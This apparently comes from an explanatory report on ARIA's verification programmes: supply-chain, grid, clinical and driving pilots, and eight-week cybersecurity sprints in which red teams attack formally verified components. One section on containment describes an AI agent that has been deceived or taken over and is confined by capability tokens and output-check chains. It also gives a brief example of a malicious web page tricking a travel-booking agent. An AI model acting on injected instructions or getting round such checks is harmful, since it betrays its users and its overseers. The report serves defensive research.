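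For instance, a token could stand for a box of vaccine that moves from "on the road" to "at customs" and then to "delivered" or "in quarantine". Suppose the box reaches customs at 5°C with no coolant left, and the air there is at 25°C. If *T* is the temperature of the vaccine and time is in hours, the model might contain the equation:

d*T*/d*t* = 0.05 × (25 − *T*)

The vaccine then reaches its 8°C limit after about 3.25 hours. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, the chance of a longer wait is e^(−3.25), or about 4%.

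Now suppose a shipping clerk knows that waits average two hours on Fridays. The chance of a breach on a Friday is then e^(−3.25/2), or about 20%. A reader couldn't tell from the equation that the Friday rule was missing, and a proof based on the one-hour average would still be valid. The numbers are invented, but they show how unwritten knowledge could change a risk estimate fivefold.

Ink & Switch demonstrates the method on an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. These examples show that one language can describe quite different physical systems, but not whether the people who run such systems could find an error in the models.

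HASH has built Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets. Jade Master's theory team, which received £279,000 from ARIA, developed a first method for checking the extended nets. The method uses Monte Carlo optimisation and is now used in Petrinaut, according to *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a page on the research funding site Manifund.

Monte Carlo methods rely on random samples, so they normally provide weaker assurance than a proof. If 10,000 independent simulations produce no failures, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 simulations without a failure. Sampling is still useful for finding faults, because people can see from one failed run exactly how a system fails.

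HASH offers an AI assistant that drafts a Petri net from a description in ordinary language. Software can run and check the draft, which gives the assistant feedback it can use to correct its mistakes. This feedback can reveal that a process gets stuck, but not that the user forgot to describe a customs rule.

### Coordinating millions of devices on the grid

In SAGEflex, Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford study how AI could control when electric cars, heat pumps and batteries use electricity, to help balance the British grid. A single control centre could not calculate and send instructions to millions of devices, so the project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together.

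People have to specify safety for the whole street as well as for each device. Suppose 100 households have car chargers that each draw 7 kilowatts, and the street's transformer can supply 500 kilowatts. If the price of electricity falls at midnight, charging then makes sense for each owner, but if every charger switches on, together they draw 700 kilowatts and overload the transformer. A useful specification would limit the total and might also have to include a rule for which cars wait.

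The Oxford team set out to write rigorous safety specifications and build a series of test problems and a platform for training and comparing controllers. Morstyn said the lack of rigorous safeguards was the main reason industry had not adopted such methods.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* briefly describes two main results that the project has since produced. The first is GradMAP, a way of training large groups of devices that accounts for uncertainty and the limits of the network. The second is a way for AI data centres to help when a power station fails. The grid's frequency then starts to fall, and supply must rise or demand must drop within seconds. Zhou and Morstyn showed that a data centre could potentially help if a learned controller briefly limited the power of its processors.

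Both results are improvements in control. PSAL Oxford mentions no safety certificate for either, and extending the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow is a separate objective. So far, there is clearer evidence that the project has produced controllers worth verifying than that it has shown how to verify them.

### Business processes and clinical trials

BPAI comes closest to the proof side of the workflow. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at Oxford planned to build probabilistic models of business processes and analyse them with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model rather than estimating it from random samples.

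A hospital might use AI to sort referrals, with a nurse checking for mistakes. If the AI wrongly marks 2% of urgent cases as routine and the nurse catches 90% of those mistakes, the hospital overlooks 2 in every 1,000 urgent cases. The calculation is exact, but somebody has to supply the 90% figure. If the AI's mistakes are mostly cases that would mislead a nurse too, the nurse may catch only half of them, and the hospital would overlook 10 in every 1,000. The people who model this system therefore have to know how the staff work with the AI, not only how often each makes mistakes alone.

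The University of Oxford announced a plan to test existing automated products against safety benchmarks and to apply the methods with industrial partners. The announcement came at the start of the project and contains no results.

Yoshida's group is also the academic partner of Lindus Health. Clinical trial design can fit a programme that avoids unsolved science because it does not require knowing whether the treatment works, which is what the trial is meant to find out. The designers mainly choose how many patients to recruit, which groups to compare and when to stop, and a model can cover a range of possible effects, from a cure to serious harm, without assuming which is true. Doctors and patients would still have to decide how much risk a participant may take for the sake of future patients.

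### Saving power in radio networks

Mobile operators can save energy by reducing an antenna's capacity when few people are using it. If they reduce it too far, calls and data connections get worse. According to the Bayes Centre, the University of Edinburgh's centre for AI and data science, Net AI used its ARIA funding to create synthetic network data and realistic test environments, so engineers can try an AI's energy-saving decisions before using them on a live network.

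Net AI's tools typically cut energy use in radio networks by 10 to 35%, and by up to 60% at individual antennas with little traffic. These figures show the field's commercial value, but they are for the company's tools in general and do not measure the ARIA project. They also include no guarantee of service quality.

The company's forecasting software is deliberately biased against underestimating demand, because poor service drives customers away. The size of such a bias depends on a human choice about how to weigh unmet demand against spare capacity. If one unit of unmet demand costs *u* and one unit of spare capacity costs *s*, the plan with the lowest average cost provides enough capacity to meet demand a fraction *u*/(*u* + *s*) of the time. An operator that considers unmet demand nine times as costly as spare capacity should therefore provide enough capacity to meet demand 90% of the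 time.

Someone in a remote village who may need to call an ambulance might put the ratio at 999 to 1, which would require enough capacity 99.9% of the time. AI can forecast traffic, but it cannot work out the right ratio from traffic data. An operator that sets the ratio by how many customers it expects to lose will give little weight to people who can't switch to another network.

### Defining "safe enough" for a car

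The University of York's SAFER-ADS project received £460,000 to study how to use frontier AI safely in a fully automated driving system, according to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). Simon Burton leads the team, which planned to work entirely in simulation.

Safety engineers already have methods for narrow components, such as a neural network that classifies objects. The York team wanted to find out how well those methods work when an AI does a broader job. A component that recognises stop signs has a clear task, and people can label thousands of pictures to test it. An AI interpreting a police officer who is waving cars through a red light has to weigh one rule against another, and people may disagree about the right answer in some test cases.

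Driving fits ARIA's criteria less well than a power grid does. The physics of braking is well known, but the behaviour of other road users is harder to model. Burton describes real driving situations as ambiguous and says current methods of verifying AI rely on data that may be flawed.

The team's other planned product was a safety case that fits existing automotive standards and regulations. People would do most of the assurance work by choosing the scenarios, deciding which evidence counts and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI would be the system they examine. The team also planned to draw on ULTIMATE, Radu Calinescu's ARIA-funded project on modelling several kinds of uncertainty. The University of York published its account in April 2025, when the grant was new, so it describes these plans but reports no findings.

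### What the second phase would have tested

ARIA had planned to choose two to four teams in early 2026, each in a different field, and fund them to work full-time. It gave the budget as £8.4m in the summary of its 2024 call and £8.2m in the main text. The teams would have used the programme's new tools to build a proof of concept and then a product. ARIA's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of these systems in its daily work by 2028.

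In the first phase, people drafted models and specifications without AI. The second phase would have tested the division of labour directly by having AI help with the same kind of work, so ARIA could have measured how much time AI saved and which errors it introduced. The teams could also have compared the resulting controllers with the operators' existing methods. Because each team would have worked in a different field, the phase would have shown whether one set of tools could serve, say, both a grid and a drug company.

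When ARIA cancelled the phase, it did not name the few teams whose "exceptional progress" might earn them an extension. SAILS appears to have continued, since in June 2026, three months after the first phase was due to finish, ARIA still described it as ARIA-funded work and asked what progress HASH hoped to make over the next year. Morinan mentioned pilots already running. A month earlier, Vilkinsons had written that HASH was developing and testing systems with chemical and drug companies as a follow-up to its work with Oxford.

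None of the published results describes a pilot that ran the whole workflow, with AI drafting the model, experts auditing it and a proof checker confirming a guarantee. HASH has most of the pieces: models based on experts' knowledge, an AI assistant that drafts Petri nets, and a first method of checking them. But it has not reported using them together on a real supply chain, and in May 2026 Vilkinsons still described probabilistic proofs of safety as something HASH was excited to add to its platform.

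HASH could test part of the missing phase with material it already has. It could give the assistant the notes from its 2025 interviews, have it draft the same supply-chain models that people wrote by hand, and ask planners who had seen neither version to look for mistakes in both. HASH could then assess how well AI drafting and human audit work together by counting the errors in each version and the share that the planners found, before anyone had a proof to check.

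## Cybersecurity projects and their red team

The physical pilots produced models and safety criteria but no published proof about a working system. ARIA's cybersecurity teams must build software, prove a property of it and let professional attackers try to break it, all within eight weeks. If the attackers succeed, they will often have found a mistake in what people chose to prove or assume.

### Why software suits proof better than a power grid

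In the call for proposals that her programme issued in May 2026, Ammann bases her case for cybersecurity on software being more predictable than physical systems. A power line can overheat for reasons that no engineer put in the model, whereas a program does only what its instructions make the processor do. She limits the argument to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. To succeed, an attacker must find an input that puts the code into a state its designers did not intend. If people can specify the acceptable behaviours, and AI can prove that the code never departs from them, no such input exists.

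At present attackers have the advantage. Defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one useful chain of flaws. AI is making such flaws easier to find. Ammann cites the model Claude Opus 4.6, which discovered 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. In her letter in SoTA Letters, Ammann describes the method behind such finds as almost mundane, since it took a short script and a little steering from an expert.

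People can fully describe software only in principle. A proof about a program needs an exact meaning for every instruction, but chip designers usually define these in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and people discover ambiguities when two implementations behave differently. Ammann also wants teams to extend their proofs down from source code, through machine code, towards the design of the chip, because attackers can still target any layer below the one a team has verified.

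Her argument also covers only pure cyber attacks, which exclude tricking employees, exploiting misconfigured systems, tampering with a supplier's product, and physical methods such as measuring a chip's power use. Ammann puts the pure-cyber share of the cost of cyberattacks at 30–40%, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise treats verification as one defence among several, and argues that better AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to it.

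Grid experts have to describe cables, weather and demand, but a software team already has an exact object to reason about. Its hardest modelling task is to write a *threat model*, which lists what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Measurements can correct a wrong cable rating, but a threat model is harder to correct this way because attackers adapt. An attacker who reads a published threat model, for example, can start with whatever it leaves out.

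In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, Joshua Saxe (2026) doubts that people can describe even software well enough. He argues that specifications never express perfectly what people want from a program. He also argues that modern programs belong to systems spread across organisations that do not share their code, so nobody can verify the whole without dangerous simplifications. The first problem applies to every project ARIA could fund, while the second depends on how much a team claims to verify. Ammann asks for components at trust boundaries, the places where data or users pass into a more protected part of a system. A team can verify one of these components without seeing everyone else's code, but it has to make assumptions about the code it cannot see.

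### What HACMS and seL4 left unsolved

Expert attackers failed to break the verified flight software of DARPA's HACMS programme. This is stronger evidence of security than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for anything the proof had missed. But Ammann concedes in her letter that formal methods have remained a specialist tool, useful in principle but rarely used at scale.

ARIA's teams need AI mainly because they have little labour of their own. A four-member team has just under half a person-year of its own labour in a six-week building phase. At the rate people verified seL4, the team could verify about 160 lines in that time. To verify all 9,300 lines of seL4 in one phase, it would have to work almost 60 times as fast. The comparison is rough, since some properties are much easier to prove than others and today's teams can reuse earlier tools, but it shows how much ARIA expects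 from AI.

For simple properties, AI already seems to provide the extra speed. According to Smith, Anthropic and Theorem have proved that libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software, will not crash. ARIA's teams need to go further and prove properties such as "only authorised staff can reach patient records". Someone then has to decide who counts as authorised and when their authorisation ends.

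### Eight-week sprints

Ammann expects a typical blue team to have two to four people and £2.5–3.5m in funding, and to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. The team builds and verifies a component for six weeks. The red team, which can view the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the component. It reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful attack. In the eighth week the blue team studies the report and chooses its next target.

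The table shows who makes the main decisions. The *proof boundary* separates what a proof covers from what it assumes.

| Decision or task | Who is responsible | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Target for each sprint | Blue team proposes, ARIA approves | Progress in AI determines how ambitious the target can be |
| Threat model | Blue team, with advice from infrastructure operators | Can suggest attacks that people overlooked |
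| Specification | Blue team | Can draft it and help to test it |
| Proof boundary | Blue team | A faster proof search lets the team assume less |
| Program and proof | Blue team directs the work | Writes code and searches for proofs |
| Attack | Independent red team | Searches for flaws and helps to develop attacks |

Ammann requires AI to be central to each project. Blue teams have to use it to do things that human effort alone could not, and proposals that apply formal methods conventionally are unlikely to succeed. She does not require AI at every step, so a cautious team could write its specification by hand and spend its whole computing budget on code and proofs. Applicants also have to explain how they will ensure that the claim they prove is the one that matters in practice.

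In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple wanted diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risk. The cybersecurity teams instead get access to ARIA's contacts among security specialists, operators of critical infrastructure and similar users. Consulting these contacts is reasonable for a question such as how often a device should change its encryption keys, but less satisfactory where a security rule affects the public, for example by determining how long a hospital can lose access to its records.

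ARIA will judge each project on the precision and completeness of its specification, the realism of its threat model and how clearly the team states its remaining assumptions. It will also consider how the system performs under attack, whether it is practical to run, and whether anyone is likely to adopt it. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment or commercialisation within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to open-source the work.

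Another criterion is whether AI "materially expands" what a team can specify, build, prove or attack. This comes closest to measuring the division of labour, but it needs a baseline. ARIA could ask teams to log the hours people spend on specifications, proofs and code each sprint. If AI is taking over the proofs as Ammann expects, the share of human time spent on specifications and assumptions should rise.

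### A worked example: who can connect to a hospital's records

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to secure connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. A similar example target in Ammann's call concerns WireGuard, a protocol that creates encrypted tunnels between devices.

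An organisation with thousands of devices needs software, called the *control plane*, to decide which devices may have tunnels to which others. It uses the devices' identities, the organisation's access policy and the current state of the network to send each device the keys and routes it needs. Ammann's threat model includes an attacker who tampers with the control plane's messages, tries to enrol an unauthorised device, or takes over a legitimate device and uses it to reach others.

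Consider a hospital whose policy lets nurses' laptops reach the records server but not the payroll server. (The hospital is an illustration, not part of the call.) A simple specification would require, for any two devices *a* and *b* and at every moment:

the control plane connects *a* and *b* ⇔ both are approved and the policy allows the connection.

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". The "only if" half keeps intruders out, and the "if" half is needed because a control plane that connected nobody would otherwise pass.

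An AI could prove this by induction. The statement is true of an empty network, which has no devices to connect. The AI then proves that if the statement is true before an event that changes the network, it is still true afterwards. It does this for each kind of event, which are enrolling a device, approving it, replacing its key, changing the policy and revoking access. The statement must then hold after any sequence of events, including sequences of a million steps, which are longer than a tester would try.

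Revocation shows why people still have to think hard about the formula. Suppose a thief takes a nurse's laptop, and an administrator revokes its access at 9:05. The control plane deletes the laptop from its records at once, so the formula holds. But the patient records server has lost contact with the control plane and keeps accepting the laptop until the update arrives at 9:20. The thief can read patients' records until then even though the proof is valid, because the formula describes the control plane's decisions and not what each device does with old instructions.

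Ammann's threat model includes stale access of this kind, so a good specification has to cover it. The designers could make every permission expire after five minutes unless the control plane renews it. The laptop would then lose access by 9:10. But if the control plane failed for more than five minutes, every nurse would lose access too. AI could help to prove that either design meets its specification, but the hospital has to choose between them. A ward that needs to check a patient's allergies in an emergency may prefer the less secure design.

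| Statement | Status | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control plane authorises only connections that the policy allows | Proved | The specification may overlook old permissions on devices |
| Every kind of network event preserves this rule | Proved | The list of events may be incomplete |
| WireGuard's tunnels are secure | Assumed | A flaw in the tunnel software could expose data |
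| Each identity belongs to the right device | Assumed | The identity service may vouch for an impostor |
| The access policy is sensible | Left to the hospital | It may give nurses more access than they need |

Earlier work supports some of the assumptions. Researchers have used a tool called Owl to verify the core security of WireGuard's opening exchange, and another called Tamarin to analyse the protocol. Ammann argues that most of the operational risk lies in the control plane, and that widely used control planes have no formal verification. The assumption about identities is weaker because a hospital may buy its identity service from another company and never see the code, the situation Saxe warns about.

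### The eight projects

ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams from a budget of £20m. It then backed eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m each. According to Ammann's programme page, they aim to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

The May call gives an example of what a proof about containment could involve. The designers assume that an attacker may already have deceived or taken over the AI agent. Each agent runs in its own compartment and holds unforgeable digital tokens for the tools, files and network addresses it may use. The proof has to show that the agent cannot do anything without a token for it. People decide which tokens each agent gets. An agent that books travel might have tokens for a calendar and an airline's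 website but not for the payroll system. A malicious web page could still trick it into booking the wrong flight, since it has permission to book flights.

In a related example, every output from an AI system has to pass through a chain of checks before it can affect anything outside. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are effective. In both examples, the guarantee covers the much simpler software around the AI rather than the AI's behaviour, which nobody knows how to specify fully.

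The first sprint was due to start on 1 September 2026. On that timetable, the red team attacked in mid-October, the first cycle finished in late October, and the second building phase is due to end in early December. At the start of December, the programme page had no sprint results, so there is no public evidence yet of whether the systems withstood attack or how much of the work AI did.

More teams may join, as Ammann has kept the blue-team competition open, with reviews every quarter. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the competition, *ARIA*, the latest round closed on 31 October and applicants were to hear by 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may fund none in a given round.

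### What a successful attack reveals

The red team tests the judgments around a proof, since a proof checker tests only the proof's steps. In the call, Ammann says a proof cannot rule out an incomplete specification, a threat model that omits a real route of attack, or a failure in the trusted base once the system is in use. She wants the red team to examine the whole argument for a system's safety, including how the verified part fits into everything around it.

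The hospital network shows how different findings would point to different human mistakes.

| What the red team demonstrates | What people got wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The server still accepts a revoked laptop | The specification ignored old permissions | Require permissions to expire |
| An attacker can delay the control plane's messages | The threat model assumed prompt delivery | Add delays and prove the property again |
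| The identity service vouches for an impostor | The team trusted a part that was unreliable | Verify that part or add an independent check |
| The installed software differs from the verified version | Nobody secured the link between them | Check the installed copy automatically |

A working attack is easier to judge than a formula because it is a concrete event. The hospital's managers can decide, without reading any logic, whether they mind a thief having 15 minutes of access. A red team also has a reason to look for failures, whereas most participants in the temporal-logic experiments did not look for them.

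Blue teams might reply that an attack was outside their threat model. Sometimes that will be fair, since a control plane cannot stop an employee from handing over a password. A useful report would separate attacks that make the proven claim false from attacks that leave it true but show that it protects too little. ARIA judges how realistic teams' threat models are, which gives teams a reason to take the second kind seriously. A team that promised very little could avoid almost every attack, but it would score badly on the value of what it had secured.

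The schedule leaves little time for repairs. The review week has to cover the red team's report, changes to methods and the choice of a new target. If the red team finds a serious gap, the blue team can repair it in the next sprint, but will then have to choose a less ambitious target. ARIA will learn more if it sometimes requires the repair and has the red team attack the same system again.

### What a week without a break leaves open

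A week in which nobody breaks the system is much weaker evidence than a successful attack. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new specification contains a serious gap, and that the red team would find such a gap in a week 30% of the time. After a week of failed attacks, the chance of a gap is still 41%. Seven independent weeks of failed attacks on the same system would lower it to about 8%. But blue teams normally choose a new target each time, so a component that they do not build on later may be attacked for only one week. Repeated attacks by the same people are also not independent, because people tend to overlook the same things twice.

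A real attacker can also take far longer. The flaw that AI found in the OpenBSD operating system had been there for 27 years, in some of the most carefully audited code in the world. ARIA's red team has some advantages over a real attacker, since it can watch the work for six weeks before it attacks and knows exactly which assumptions the blue team has made. But attackers who follow a design from its first day may come to share the designers' view of what matters.

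Having eight projects makes thorough attacks harder. Ammann's call describes a red team that works with three to five blue teams at once and has £2–3m for the whole period to November 2027. That period has room for about seven sprints, allowing for breaks. If all eight projects need an attack in every sprint, the budget comes to between £36,000 and £54,000 per attack, including salaries. Each blue team may spend about four times that on computing alone in the same sprint. ARIA may have enlarged the red team's contract when it funded more projects. If it did not, either the attacks will be shallower than Ammann planned or the red team will have to skip some systems in some sprints.

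If the red team spends a week attacking a verified control plane and fails to break it, ARIA could learn more from the result by adding a comparison. In a test laboratory, the team could spend the same time attacking an unverified product that does the same job, with its maker's permission. If the attackers broke the unverified product by midweek but made no progress against the verified one all week, the proof would probably be part of the reason. If they broke neither, the result would be stronger evidence about the attackers' ability than about the proof. Ammann asks applicants for the red-team contract to be honest about what an evaluation can and cannot establish, and a comparison of this kind would give them evidence for that assessment.

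### Why the attackers need AI too

Ammann rules out red teams that do not use AI. The projects are supposed to protect against a growing number of attackers who use AI models, and a red team without AI would be a poor substitute for those attackers. AI also helps a small team study several unfamiliar systems in the same week.

The red team's AI has to look for different flaws from those automated testing usually finds, because a good proof has already excluded crashes and memory errors within its boundary. The remaining flaws are often logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, and these rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that a red team with a week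 could run a useful search without months of preparation.

Unfamiliar systems may need months of preparation. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the Miden virtual machine, a new system with its own programming language and almost no developer tools. The firm's AI agents spent six months building program analysis tools and a mathematical model of the machine in the proof language Lean. The tools uncovered security problems, including a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs. ARIA's red team could not prepare on this scale for every new target. It would do better on components that implement familiar protocols, because tools for those already exist.

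After an AI finds suspicious behaviour, someone has to judge whether it breaks an implicit rule, because such rules exist only in people's expectations. For example, it might report that a doctor can open the records of patients on another ward, which could be a serious leak or the way the hospital covers night shifts. If the AI produced 200 such reports and each took 15 minutes to assess, the work would take 50 hours. Software can discard reports of behaviour that it cannot reproduce, but someone who knows the hospital has to judge the rest.

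The two sides may also rely on the same AI. If one commercial model helps write a specification and then helps attack it, it may overlook the same missing rule both times. The red team could reduce this risk by using at least one model from a different developer, and by having some members write down their own ideas for attacks before seeing any AI suggestions.
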